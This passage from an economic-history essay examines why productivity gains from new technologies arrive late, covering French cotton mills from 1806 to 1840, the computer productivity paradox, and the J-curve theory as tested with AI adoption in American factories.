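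According to the IMF (2025), steam's effect also came late because using it fully meant moving workers into factories. That was a large change, but it did not depend on steam. French cotton spinners moved into factories that ran mostly on water power, and their records let researchers study the reorganisation separately from steam power.

### French cotton mills, 1806 to 1840

Before mechanisation, people spun cotton at home, one thread at a time. In the 1760s and 1770s, British inventors developed the spinning jenny, the water frame and the mule, each of which could spin many threads at once. By one estimate, the first jennies tripled output per worker. Spinning moved into mills because the machines usually needed water power and their owners wanted to supervise the workers.

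*Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) follows this change in France using government surveys of individual plants. The data cover 340 mechanised cotton mills in 1806 and 528 in a manufacturing census of around 1840. The paper compares these mills with ironworks and paper mills, using similar records. Those industries also adopted new British technology in these years, but they had worked in plants for centuries and could fit the new equipment into them. Paper makers, for example, could install a machine that formed the paper and leave the rest of the process unchanged.

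In 1806 a cotton mill at the 90th percentile produced 8.7 times as much per worker, by value, as one at the 10th percentile. By 1840 the ratio had fallen to 3.2. Average productivity rose by 82%, measured as a difference in logarithms, so output per worker in a typical mill grew by a factor of about 2.3. All these mills were already mechanised when they entered the data, so the diffusion formula for electrification, in which each adopter gets the full saving at once, cannot account for the rise.

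The improvement was concentrated among the least productive plants. Between 1806 and 1840, output per worker rose to about 3.8 times its initial level at the 10th percentile and 1.4 times at the 90th (converted from logarithms). In the other two industries, high- and low-productivity plants improved at more similar rates.

| Industry | Yearly growth at the 10th percentile | At the median | At the 90th percentile | Plants that survived to 1840 |
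|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spinning, from 1806 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Ironworks, from 1811 | 2.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 38% |
| Paper mills, from 1794 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 12% |

These percentiles compare largely different sets of mills, since only about 17 of the 340 mills in the 1806 survey were still running in 1840 and nearly all the later ones were new. The mills that closed had been much less productive than the survivors, and better ones replaced them. Juhász and colleagues matched mills by owner and location, so they may have counted some mills that changed hands as closures. To address this, they also looked at places that had only one cotton mill in 1806, and found that 13% of these still had one in 1840. For ironworks the figure was 53%.

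Survey errors could also have widened the early spread, because officials did not clean the 1806 returns as they did the later census. But errors should widen the range at both ends, and the early returns for iron and paper, which were equally uncleaned, do not show the same pattern.

### Better organisation or better machines

Early mill owners had to solve several problems that had no standard solution. Cotton passed continuously from one machine to the next, so the machines had to keep pace with one another. Floors had to be wide enough for one worker to tend two mules back to back. The building had to carry power to every storey, withstand vibration and let in daylight, and cotton dust made gas lighting a fire hazard. Owners also had to work out how to pay people. Merchants had paid home spinners by the piece, but in a mill the whole production line set the pace, so it was hard to measure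 each person's contribution. Some owners paid teams, and others hired whole families and paid them by the piece.

A simplified version of the study's model shows why such problems leave some mills far behind. Suppose a mill has to get five things right and each mistake halves its output per worker. If owners get each thing right 80% of the time, about a third of mills make no mistakes, while about a quarter make two or more and produce at most a quarter as much per worker as the best mills. If owners later get each thing right 95% of the time, only about 2% of mills make two or more mistakes. Average output per worker rises by about half, though it doesn't change at the best mills.

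Better machines alone should have raised output in the best mills too, but those mills improved little. No major new type of spinning machine spread until the 1840s, although builders kept improving the existing ones. Domestic manufacturers sold all three types, so mills did not have to wait to get them. Juhász and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 76 mills that used the oldest machine, the jenny, and found the same pattern.

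In 1806, mills younger than the median age of three years produced about 78% more per worker than older mills. The advantage stayed between roughly 64% and 84% after adjusting separately for machine type, number of workers and spindles per worker. This suggests that learning to organise a factory mattered more than learning to run the machines, which would have favoured the older mills. Owners who built later could copy better layouts, while earlier owners were stuck with their existing buildings. By 1840 younger mills no longer had this advantage.

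Records of 58 mill buildings with known founding dates give more direct evidence, though the sample is small. Mills built before 1820 had up to seven storeys, and their floor plans ranged from square to ten times as long as wide. Later mills mostly had about three storeys and were about twice as long as wide. Records of larger and better-known mills were more likely to survive, so the sample probably understates how much early owners experimented. The sample also has no productivity figures, so the study could show only that mills close to the later standard were more likely to last until 1840.

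Differences in productivity by location fit the same explanation. In 1806, cotton mills closer to one of France's most productive mills tended to produce more per worker than others in the same department. By 1840 this link was less than a fifth as strong. In iron and paper, it was less than a third as strong as in cotton even at the start of the period studied. Juhász and colleagues do not claim that being nearby caused the higher productivity, but there are accounts of how knowledge spread between mills. Near Toulouse, for example, local owners hired the English engineers who had just finished building a neighbour's mill.

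None of this measures organisation directly, and other local advantages may explain part of the gain. But weak mills disappeared, young mills led in productivity and the best mills barely improved, all in the one industry that had to invent its factories. Learning to organise explains this pattern better than improved machines do.

### How long, and how to tell

The delays in these cases varied too much to give a standard waiting time for a new tool. Railways reached their largest contribution within 40 years of the first major line, while mill engines took more than a century. French cotton mills caught up in about 35 years. In Britain, where the spinning machines were invented, mill design became standard only around 1830, some 50 to 60 years later. The wait depended on what was missing. Steam needed better boilers and an understanding of heat, and rearranging a factory in 1800 would not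 have made Watt's engine burn less coal. The spinning machines were already good enough, and owners could learn the rest by looking at better mills.

The spread between adopters helps distinguish these situations. When some users do several times better than others with much the same equipment, the tool can already do more than the average suggests, and the average can rise even if the tool does not improve. But some spread is normal. In 1977 an American plant at the 90th percentile of its narrowly defined industry was typically about four times as productive as one at the 10th, so the French ratio of 8.7 in 1806 was unusually high, while the 3.2 of 1840 was ordinary.

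A wide spread in productivity can also reflect different circumstances. In the 1820s, Cornish mines got far more power from a pound of coal than Lancashire mills did. The mills had cheap coal and little reason to buy the more expensive engine, so their lower efficiency was not a sign of bad management. In French cotton spinning, by contrast, there were signs that owners were still learning: the weakest mills closed, newer mills did better with the same machines, and the gap narrowed while the best mills changed little.

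## Computers and the productivity statistics, 1970 to 2010

American total factor productivity grew by about 1.45% a year between 1929 and 1966, then by only 0.04% a year between 1966 and 1989. David takes these estimates from his work with the economist Moses Abramovitz. At the earlier rate, the same labour and capital would have produced about 39% more in 1989 than in 1966, but they produced only about 1% more. Over the same years, computers moved from centres run by specialists to the desks of secretaries and shipping clerks.

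Productivity growth slowed further as personal computers spread. In the official figures that David reports, output per hour grew by about 3.1% a year in 1950–1972, 1.3% in 1972–1988 and 0.8% in 1988–1996. The oil shocks of the 1970s and the recession of the early 1980s were over by 1988, so they can't explain the drop after that year.

Rapid innovation had coincided with slow growth in total factor productivity before. From the 1830s to the 1880s, American output per hour rose mostly because workers had more machinery, and total factor productivity grew very little. But total factor productivity had grown much faster for decades before 1966, and economists wanted to know why the faster growth had ended.

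Solow's remark combined two questions: why productivity growth fell after the mid-1960s, and why computers did not raise it again. Computers were too rare to have much effect when the fall began. *Raising the Speed Limit* (Jorgenson and Stiroh, 2000) estimates that computers added less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth between 1959 and 1973. Some economists nevertheless blamed the slowdown on the long time firms needed to learn the new technology in the 1970s. Others doubted that the cost of learning was large enough to explain the slowdown, and one showed that the result depends heavily on how a model describes the learning.

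### A small share of the economy

Growth accounting multiplies the growth of each input by its share of national income. The reasoning is that firms keep buying an input until the last dollar they spend on it earns no more than it costs, so an input's earnings indicate what it adds to output. In Daniel Sichel's estimate for 1987 to 1993, computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and software about 0.7%. Multiplying their growth rates by these shares gives

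contribution to growth = 17% × 0.009 + 15% × 0.007 = 0.15 + 0.11 = 0.26 percentage points a year

The stock of computer hardware was doubling about every four and a half years, yet hardware and software together added only a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth.

Nobody can observe computers' share of income directly, so Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, estimate it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. For a personal computer in 1997, they add a net return of 4%, the same as for any other capital, to 30% for depreciation and 34% for the yearly fall in the price of an equivalent machine. The total is 68%, so a firm with a $2,000 computer would need to earn about $1,360 from it that year. Multiplying this rate by the value of all firms' computers and dividing by total income gives the share. It was low because firms owned few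 computers relative to their other capital. Jorgenson and Stiroh estimate that even in 1998, computers, software and communications equipment together made up only 3.4% of the country's tangible capital.

When Oliner and Sichel first did this calculation in 1994, they concluded that there had never been a puzzle, only unrealistic expectations. Their conclusion explains well why computers did not revive growth, but it does not explain why growth had fallen, an objection David raised to Sichel's calculation.

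The calculation also assumes that computers earn a normal return and bring no large extra benefit to anyone besides their buyers. David points out that if this were true, the paradox would return in another form, since one would have to explain why networks of computers did not also benefit other people, when one would expect them to.

### Price indexes and services

In the mid-1990s a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin concluded that the American consumer price index overstated the rise in the cost of living by about 1.1 percentage points a year. David thinks the error in the price indexes for national output was perhaps half as large. Adding 0.6 to 1.1 points to measured growth would raise total factor productivity growth in 1966–1989 to between 0.64% and 1.14% a year. That is still 0.3 to 0.8 points below the earlier rate, even if the whole error began in 1966, and the commission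 found nothing to suggest that it did.

The error could have grown if the economy shifted towards work that is hard to measure. A unit of banking or legal advice is much harder to define than a tonne of steel. The economist Zvi Griliches classed construction, trade, finance, insurance, property and other services as hard to measure. Their average share of private output rose from 49.6% in 1947–1969 to 59.7% in 1969–1990, and their measured output per hour grew about 1.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest. A ten-point shift towards these sectors should lower overall productivity growth by about 0.14 points a year. David's calculation gives 0.13, which is less than 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity.

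Abramovitz and David also tried the more extreme assumption that price indexes for the private economy overstated inflation by 1.6 points a year, that the whole error came from the hard-to-measure industries, and that it had been there since the late 1940s. As those industries grew, so did the error for the economy as a whole, but this increase again accounted for only 12% of the slowdown. David treats this as an upper limit.

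Both calculations leave out the possibility that measurement got worse within services. Consistent with that possibility, measured productivity growth slowed more sharply after 1969 in the hard-to-measure group than elsewhere. But detailed figures from the economist Robert Gordon show that growth also slowed in many industries whose output is easy to measure, and a growing error in services could not have caused that.

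New products are a more promising explanation for a growing measurement error. Computers made it cheaper to design goods and track stock, so firms offered more varieties, and price indexes tend to include new goods late. Assuming that shops stocked half of what manufacturers launched, David estimates from American supermarket figures that new products rose from about 9% of the goods on the shelves in 1975 to about 46% in 1992. Triplett objected that the number of products had grown faster before 1972 than after. David replied that the error depends on how quickly new products replace old ones, regardless of the total number. But he did not estimate the effect on measured productivity, and he suspected that the average new variety was worth less to shoppers as varieties multiplied.

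Software prices had a different flaw. For programs that firms wrote for themselves, American statisticians used the cost of writing them as the price. This assumes that programmers never become more productive, so it would hide any gain from better programming tools. Jorgenson and Stiroh calculate that only about 38% of software investment in 1998 had a price index that adjusted for quality. The official figures therefore probably understated software output. The effect on total factor productivity is less clear, because firms also use that software as capital, so a correction would raise both output and input.

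### What firms did with personal computers

David himself attributes the missing gain to the kind of computer that firms bought. In the 1970s many offices used machines built for one job. Word-processing systems let typists reuse stored text in contracts, purchase orders and insurance forms. Digital Equipment Corporation, the leading maker of minicomputers, sold complete systems for newspapers and factories. Personal computers displaced most of these machines during the 1980s because they could run programs from many suppliers and seemed easier to upgrade.

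The drawback of a general machine was that each firm had to adapt it to its own tasks. According to David, owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, including software, training, repairs and support. He calls this widely recognised but cites no study for it. If a $2,000 machine cost $20,000 to own, halving its price would lower the total by only 5%. Faster chips did not help much either, since software makers used the extra speed to add features, which took longer to learn.

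Personal computers added work to tasks such as writing a letter. A typist with a typewriter needed paper and a draft. With a personal computer, the firm also needed page formats, file servers, backups and someone to fix the machine, and the writer had more choices to make. The letters looked better, but firms did not necessarily write more of them in the same time. Many personal computers also served mainly as terminals for the old mainframe and used only a small part of their power, much as new motors turned the old shafts at the Taftville mill.

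David's account gives a plausible reason for weak gains in office work, and it implies that firms could do better by redesigning the work. He does not claim that the average computer saved nothing, and he does not estimate the time lost. Few organisations recorded how long such tasks took, so there was little data to base an estimate on.

### The upturn after 1995

Labour productivity in American business outside farming grew by 2.66% a year in 1996–1999, a full percentage point faster than in 1991–1995. The table gives Oliner and Sichel's estimates of how much each source contributed to this growth, in percentage points a year.

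| Source of growth in output per hour | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computers, software and communications equipment per hour | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.94 |
| More of other capital per hour | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Labour quality | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Total factor productivity in making computers and their chips | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Total factor productivity elsewhere | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
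| Total | 1.43 | 1.61 | 2.66 |

The first row covers the use of information technology and the fourth covers its production. A chip maker that gets twice the computing power from the same plant and staff raises its total factor productivity. A bank that buys computers built with those chips raises its own total factor productivity only if the computers do more for it than their cost implies. Greater use added 0.46 points to the speed-up and better production added 0.26, together about two thirds of it.

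The contribution of computer use to growth is the growth rate of hardware multiplied by hardware's share of income. It was small before 1995 and large afterwards because both rose. In the early 1990s hardware grew by about 17% a year and accounted for 1.4% of income. In the late 1990s it grew by 36% a year, measured in logarithms, and accounted for 1.8%. Buyers were responding to falling prices, which according to Jorgenson and Stiroh dropped by about 15% a year in 1990–1995 and 28% in 1995–1998.

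Oliner and Sichel also inferred efficiency gains in chip making from prices. If chips get much cheaper while the costs of making them hold steady, the makers must have become more efficient or accepted lower profits. They estimated that total factor productivity in chip making grew by about 45% a year in 1996–1999. Weak demand during the Asian financial crisis might also have pushed prices down, but Intel's profit margin rose from an average of 20% to 25%. Oliner and Sichel call this evidence far from definitive.

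Jorgenson and Stiroh found a similar split between makers and users of computers, using a broader measure of the economy. Total factor productivity growth rose from 0.34% a year in 1973–1995 to 0.99% in 1995–1998, and they traced much of the gain to the industries that made computers and chips. Finance, insurance, property and other services were among the heaviest users of computers, but their productivity growth continued to lag. Jorgenson and Stiroh found little evidence that gains spilled over from makers to users, though they accepted that poor measures of service output might hide some.

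The productivity gap between the industries that made computers and those that bought them may be partly a statistical effect. Statisticians adjusted computer price indexes for speed and memory, so a machine that was twice as fast at the same price counted as a large price cut. They made no such adjustment for most other industries. David warned that this could exaggerate the gap.

By the time the Federal Reserve Bank of New York issued *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a consensus was forming that both making and using computers had contributed to the revival. The evidence for use was weaker because growth accounting does not measure what computers did for their buyers. It assumes that computers earned a normal return and calculates their contribution from what firms spent. If firms had wasted half the money, the estimated contribution of 0.46 points would have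 been much the same, and the waste would have lowered total factor productivity elsewhere.

The economist Michael Kiley assumed instead that buying new computers disrupts a firm's work. He estimated that hardware had reduced growth by about 0.27 percentage points a year in 1985–1998 and would add about half a point once the investment boom ended. His estimates quantify a version of the delay explanation. Oliner and Sichel objected that computers need constant support even after firms are used to them, so the costs would not fall as Kiley's model implies.

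Gordon thought computer users contributed little to the upturn. In 1999 he attributed the whole rise in the underlying trend to computer manufacturing and the rest of the upturn to the business cycle. Revised official data weakened his case. His updated estimate put the rise in the trend at about 0.5 percentage points, of which computer manufacturing explained 0.3. As with the 1920s surge, the answer depends partly on how one separates a boom from a change in trend, which is hard during the boom.

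### Firms that reorganised

Evidence from individual firms is closer to a direct test of whether computers helped their users. *Information Technology, Workplace Organization and the Demand for Skilled Labor* (Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 1999) combines data on firms' use of computers with a survey of their managers to test whether computers and new ways of working are complements, meaning that each is worth more alongside the other. For example, if computers alone raised a firm's output by 2%, reorganisation alone lowered it by 1%, and the two together raised it by 5%, the separate effects would add up to 1% and the other 4 percentage points would come from the combination.

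Bresnahan and colleagues found that computers complemented a style of organisation in which ordinary workers had broader jobs, teams managed themselves and managers delegated decisions. Firms with more of either also tended to have more skilled staff. In the version of the paper published in 2002, they added new products and services, and estimated that computers, organisation and new products reinforced one another's effects on productivity.

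This supports David's view that firms had to change before computers raised productivity, much as factory owners had to rebuild their factories around unit drive. But firms chose whether to reorganise, and a well-run firm may be more likely both to buy computers and to give its workers more say. The pattern would then partly reflect good management.

Other firm-level research had found that computers seemed to earn far higher returns than other capital. David gives two reasons. Computers lose value so fast that they need a high gross return just to break even. Firms with many computers also tended to have better-educated workers, more training and more reorganisation, and once researchers allowed for these, most of the apparent excess disappeared. Nathalie Greenan and Jacques Mairesse studied French manufacturers and found that allowing for the quality of the workforce was enough to remove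 the excess. So part of the apparent return on computers was a return on people and procedures, and official figures mostly do not count spending on these as investment.

Gains at individual firms also may not add up to gains for the country. These studies usually measured revenue per unit of input, because firms make different things and researchers could compare their output only in money. A shop that uses computers to win customers from a rival raises its own revenue, but the two shops together may sell no more than before.

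### The fading, and the industries that used computers

The faster growth lasted about ten years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that American labour productivity grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016. Productivity growth also slowed in 28 of the 29 other countries in their data. The recession after the financial crisis does not seem to be the cause, since growth still slowed in 28 of the 30 countries even with 2008 and 2009 left out.

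The diffusion formula predicts a temporary acceleration. Ten years of growth at 2.8% instead of about 1.5% leave output per hour roughly 14% higher than it would otherwise have been, and that gain remains after growth slows. Gordon interprets the same decade as a one-off departure from a long decline in productivity growth. The two interpretations agree about the past but differ on whether another such decade is likely.

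Kiley's version of the delay fits the data less well. By his account, the disruption should have eased when the contributions from making and using information technology both fell after 2000, leaving a lasting gain of about half a percentage point a year. Productivity growth held up for a few years but then fell by more than half, so a larger slowdown from some other cause must have outweighed any lasting gain.

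In *Return of the Solow Paradox?*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014) tested the gains from using computers without assuming a normal return. They examined whether, among 387 American manufacturing industries from 1980 to 2009, those that put a larger share of their investment into computers had faster growth in output per worker. They measured output as the value of goods shipped, adjusted for prices.

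Across all the industries, those that spent more on computers clearly gained more in productivity. An industry one standard deviation above the average in computer spending gained roughly 10% more per decade, but nearly all of that difference came from the industries that made computers. Among the other 359 industries, the advantage of heavy users was at most a few per cent in the late 1990s, shrank after 2001 and was gone by 2009.

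The choice of measure made some difference. Acemoglu and colleagues also used government surveys from 1988 and 1993 of plants' use of 17 advanced technologies, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools, in 120 of the industries. Output per worker rose faster in industries that had adopted more of these technologies, but again the advantage stopped growing at the end of the 1990s.

From the 1990s on, shipments from the manufacturing industries that used computers most fell relative to those of other manufacturers. This was surprising because these industries should have sold more if computers had cut their costs. Their output per worker rose only because employment fell even faster than shipments. Unmeasured quality improvements might explain a fall in price-adjusted shipments, but shipments also fell in current dollars.

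This is strong evidence against a large gain confined to heavy users of computers in manufacturing. It can't rule out a gain shared by every industry, because the method compares industries with one another, so a shared gain would cancel out. The regressions are also descriptive, so the results would reflect anything else that affected heavy users in those years, such as foreign competition. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that computers may have transformed work outside manufacturing, but note that earlier research found the gains of the 1990s were at least as strong within it.

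### Which explanation fits

The small-share argument fits more of this record than the other explanations do. It accounts for computers' small contribution to productivity growth before 1995, the larger one when firms' purchases soared, and the smaller one after the boom ended, without assuming a hidden period of learning. In terms of Amdahl's law, computers affected a small but growing share of the economy's costs. Mismeasurement explains some of the slowdown but probably not much, unless the problem of measuring new products was far larger than anyone has shown.

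Evidence from individual firms supports the delay explanation, but the pattern across industries does not. The explanation predicts rising total factor productivity among the users of a new technology, as in the 1920s, when growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. The gains of the 1990s were more concentrated. *The Impact of Information Technology on Postwar US Economic Growth* (Jorgenson 2015) finds that productivity gains since the war came disproportionately from the industries that produce information technology.

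The delay explanation may still account for some of the improvement outside the computer and chip industries. Oliner and Sichel estimate that annual total factor productivity growth there rose by about 0.3 percentage points in the late 1990s, but nobody knows how much of that came from firms learning to use computers. Online commerce can't have been a large part of it. Even assuming a high estimate of $135 billion in online sales in 1999 and a saving of 10%, they calculate a gain of well under 0.1 points a year.

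The dispute is hard to settle because many of the heaviest users of computers were banks, insurers and other service firms, whose output is the hardest to measure. The original fall in productivity growth is also poorly understood. Oliner and Sichel call it mysterious and do not try to explain it.

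## Artificial intelligence in American factories and the productivity J-curve

Official investment figures mostly leave out the training and reorganisation that firms pay for when they adopt computers. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) built a general theory on this omission in *The Productivity J-Curve*. The complementary investments that a technology needs before it becomes productive often create intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form. When a firm pays staff to redesign its warehouse routines, for example, it will use the new routines for years, but statisticians record the wages as a cost and count no output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms build intangible capital and too high once they use it, so its graph dips and then climbs, roughly like the letter J.

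### How large the error is

Syverson (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, a set of slides about the paper, gives a short version of the formula:

true growth − measured growth = (I / Y) × gI − (R / Y) × gU

Both growth rates on the left are for total factor productivity. Y is measured output. I is the value of the uncounted capital that firms build in a year, and gI is its growth rate. U is the total stock of uncounted capital, gU is its growth rate, and R is the income it earns. The term with I adds output that statisticians miss, and the term with U removes a gain that they credit to efficiency but that came from uncounted capital.

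When a technology is new, firms quickly raise their unmeasured investment in it from almost nothing while the stock of hidden capital is still small, so true productivity growth exceeds measured growth. Later, investment levels off but the stock keeps growing and producing income, so measured growth is too high. If investment and the stock eventually grow at the same rate, the error almost disappears, however large the stock is. For example, if investment is 10% of output, income from the stock is 12%, and both grow by 3% a year, true growth minus measured growth is 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06 percentage points.

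### A firm that builds a new process

Suppose a firm has 100 staff who each make one unit of output a year. For two years, 10 of them work on a new production process instead. The process is ready at the start of year 3, and the 10 return to making goods. The new process raises the firm's output by 5%.

| Year | Staff making goods | Measured output | Uncounted investment | Growth in measured output per head |
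|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 10 | −10.0% |
| 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0% |
| 3 | 100 | 105 | 0 | +16.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 105 | 0 | 0% |

The firm gave up 20 units of output to develop the process. Suppose an asset like this must earn 25% of the original investment each year to cover interest and the risk of going out of date. The extra 5 units a year are then exactly its normal return.

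In year 1, uncounted investment rises from 0 to 10 units, which is 10% of the previous year's output. Adding this to the measured fall of 10% gives true growth of zero. In year 3, the investment drops by 10 units and the process starts to earn 5. Together these are 15 units, or 16.7% of the previous year's output, and subtracting that from the measured rise again gives true growth of zero. Measured productivity fell and then rose sharply, while true total factor productivity never changed. Output per head is permanently 5% higher because staff now work with a better asset.

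If the process had turned out to be useless, measured output would have been 90, 90 and then 100, a jump of 11% in year 3. Productivity therefore recovers after a dip even when the investment was a waste, because people go back to their old work. Only a rise above the starting level suggests that the firm built something valuable, and during the two years of the dip the figures are the same for a good process and a useless one.

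### Computers, software and research

Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate how much hidden capital firms had built around earlier technologies. Investors value a whole company, including its procedures and know-how. If two companies are alike except that one owns an extra million dollars' worth of computers and is worth 12 million dollars more, then something besides the hardware accounts for the other 11 million. Their 2019 chapter cites a 2002 estimate that each dollar of computer capital was associated with roughly 12 dollars of market value. They interpret the difference as the value of redesigned processes and trained staff.

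The 2021 paper adds the hidden capital tied to computer hardware and software to the American accounts. This adjustment makes total factor productivity 15.9% higher than in the official figures by the end of 2017. An earlier version of the paper put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004 and found the effect strongest for software and weaker for hardware. Adjusting for research and development made little difference to growth, because firms had funded it fairly steadily for decades and the two parts of the formula nearly cancel in that case.

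These corrections raise the level of productivity a good deal but explain little of the slowdown after 2004. The gap widened from 11.3% to 15.9% in 13 years, which adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, while growth in output per hour had fallen by 1.5 points. The corrections explain less than 0.3 points of that fall, because they also raise growth in the years before 2005.

AI was still too small by then to explain the productivity slowdown. Worldwide investment in private AI companies rose from $589 million in 2012 to over $5 billion in 2016. Even if all of it had been American and each dollar had come with ten dollars of unmeasured investment, unmeasured output would have grown by about $45 billion in four years, or roughly 0.06% of GDP a year. Large firms' own spending on AI would add to this, but it would have to be many times larger to account for a slowdown of 1.5 points.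 The earlier version of the paper likewise found that the effect of AI-related capital was small but growing.

### AI in American manufacturing

The most direct test of the theory with AI is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which used confidential Census Bureau data to see whether American factories that adopted AI went through a dip and a recovery in productivity. The four authors, who include Brynjolfsson, mark the December 2025 draft as preliminary.

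The team worked with the Census Bureau to write questions on AI for a 2021 survey of manufacturing plants. The survey defined AI as a machine-based system that learns about its environment and then makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for a goal people have set. It asked plant managers whether they used AI in six areas, such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting, and whether they used particular technologies, such as machine vision or AI-enabled robots. It asked separately about predictive analytics, meaning statistical forecasting that does not learn by itself, so that managers would not confuse it with AI.

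*The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey answered by about 28,500 plants. It reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI, against about 65% that used predictive analytics, and that AI was involved in only about 8% of production. The survey came before the language-model tools of late 2022, so its results concern cameras that spot defects and software that schedules machines or predicts breakdowns. Using a chatbot to write code does not require a new assembly line, so the size and length of the J-curve's initial productivity dip may not carry over to such tools.

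A second dataset covers about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 and 2017 and has a narrower measure of AI. McElheran and colleagues assume that practically none of these firms used AI in 2012.

As with computers, better-run plants may be more likely to adopt AI. The study uses several methods to account for this, and their results differ greatly. The table gives the change in total factor productivity for a plant or firm whose AI use is higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much AI use varies.

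| Comparison | How it deals with selection | Change in productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021 | Adjusts for size, capital, other software, management practices, staff education and more | −1.3% |
| Different plants in 2021, using an instrument | Uses only the variation in AI use that goes with managers' answers about AI expertise | −44% |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | Compares each firm with itself | −1.9% |

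Before any adjustments, AI-using plants look more productive. The advantage vanishes once size and industry are accounted for, and it becomes a clear loss only after an adjustment for capital, because AI-using plants also had more equipment. Low productivity in 2019 weakly predicted AI use in 2021, which could produce an apparent loss even if AI had no effect. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes lasting differences in productivity, but a firm that adopted AI because it was already in decline would still distort the result.

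An instrument is something that affects whether plants adopt AI but does not affect productivity in any other way. The study's instrument is managers' answers to a question about what kept them from using AI. Plants that did not name a lack of AI expertise used 0.08 standard deviations more AI than plants that did, and after the usual adjustments they had about 6% lower output per worker. The method attributes all of that 6% to the small difference in AI use and multiplies it by about twelve to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation, which also multiplies any error in the 6% by about twelve.

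A manager who has no plans for AI has little reason to complain about a lack of AI experts, so the complaint may come mostly from ambitious and productive plants, which could bias the results. McElheran and colleagues checked this by looking at workshops that make small custom batches and firms with a single plant, where the complaint made no difference to AI use. If the complaint were a sign of good management, plants in these groups that reported it should also be more productive. They found differences of only 1 to 2%, which could be due to chance. But the check is weak because the margins of error include the 6% difference in the full sample.

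McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% loss, rather than to the typical plant, to the roughly 3% of plants in their sample that adopted AI only because they had the expertise. These plants had less of their information in digital form than most. The same method implies a loss of about $11 million per plant, as much as the average plant's yearly profit. An average loss of 1 to 2% is much better supported, and two quite different comparisons give that estimate. McElheran and colleagues claimed "causal evidence" of J-shaped returns in the abstract of an earlier Census Bureau version of *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, but dropped the phrase from the December abstract.

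### Which plants lost, and what came later

Older plants and firms lost the most. The estimates imply that firms younger than about 13 years gained from AI between 2012 and 2017, while older firms lost. In the 2021 plant estimates, which again use the instrument, the loss came almost entirely from plants at least 25 years old.

The study attributes part of this to management, because older plants that adopted AI dropped practices that had helped them before, especially reviewing performance figures regularly with shop-floor staff and making sure workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that this alone would cut productivity by about 32%, and call it roughly half of the 68% loss they estimate for old plants. However, percentage losses can't be added this way, and in logarithms, which can, the share is about a third. Steam-era factories had a similar problem with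 obsolete layouts they could not easily change, though here the owners gave up practices that were still useful.

The dip was smaller at plants that continuously produced a few products, which gives an algorithm plenty of similar data. Firms expanding into new markets lost less, while pursuing a cost-cutting strategy made no clear difference. Plants that did not use AI but belonged to firms that used it elsewhere appeared about 40% more productive. That estimate comes from a similar instrument and should be treated with similar caution, but it raises the possibility that several plants can benefit from what one learns without each going through the dip.

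McElheran and colleagues then followed the 2017 adopters to 2021. Over the four years, firms with one standard deviation more AI grew employment by 0.8% more than others, revenue by 0.5% more and revenue per worker by 0.3% more. The sector as a whole cut employment by about 1.5%. The gain in revenue per worker was about 2% for the youngest firms and shrank with firm age.

A gain of 0.3% over four years recovers less than a fifth of the initial loss of about 1.9%, although the two measures of productivity are not quite the same. Productivity seems to have been rising again by 2021, but the average adopter was probably still below where it started. The data end too soon to show whether or when adopters became more productive than they were before. They also cover only firms that survived. If AI pushed some struggling firms out of business, their losses are missing from the later figures. McElheran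 and colleagues accept that some upward bias probably remains and that the long-term effects could be worse than they estimate.

### Finding the hidden investment

Without direct evidence of the uncounted investment, anyone can interpret a disappointing productivity figure as the start of a J-curve. The firm in the example has the same measured productivity in year 2 whether or not its process later succeeds.

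Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use stock-market values to find assets that statisticians miss, since investors have a reason to look for them. In the 2019 chapter, they argue that people who forecast companies' future wealth and people who measure past performance will disagree most during technological change. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) have since applied the method to France, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, estimating what the market pays for listed firms' research, software and organisational capital.

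This answer has some force for computers, where investors had decades to see which companies did well, but it is much weaker for a new technology. Share prices rise when investors expect large profits, whether or not anyone has built a better process. If people have oversold the technology, prices will be too high for the same reason forecasts are, so a high price cannot rule out overselling. Between March 2000 and October 2002 the technology-heavy NASDAQ index lost more than three quarters of its value, a far larger fall than any plausible loss of know-how at those companies. A high price can also reflect market power, since a company without competitors can charge more without being more efficient. The estimate of 12 dollars per dollar of computers is a correlation, and part of it could arise because well-managed firms buy more computers. Market prices also do not directly measure unlisted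 firms, which include many small manufacturers.

The factory study uses data from inside firms, which is closer to the evidence needed to test the theory. After adopting AI, plants held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, so adoption did disrupt production, at least among the plants to which the instrument applies. But official figures already count the goods and robots, so they are not the missing investment. The main change to intangible capital that the study documents is a loss, because old plants gave up some management practices.

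McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses mainly to real disruption, not mismeasurement. The formula in the 2021 paper also produces a J-curve, but it assumes that the missing output exists and could be measured with better statistics. The factories really did produce less, so correcting the accounts would not eliminate the loss. Whether the lost output led to any benefit depends on what the plants learned, which McElheran and colleagues infer from later growth.

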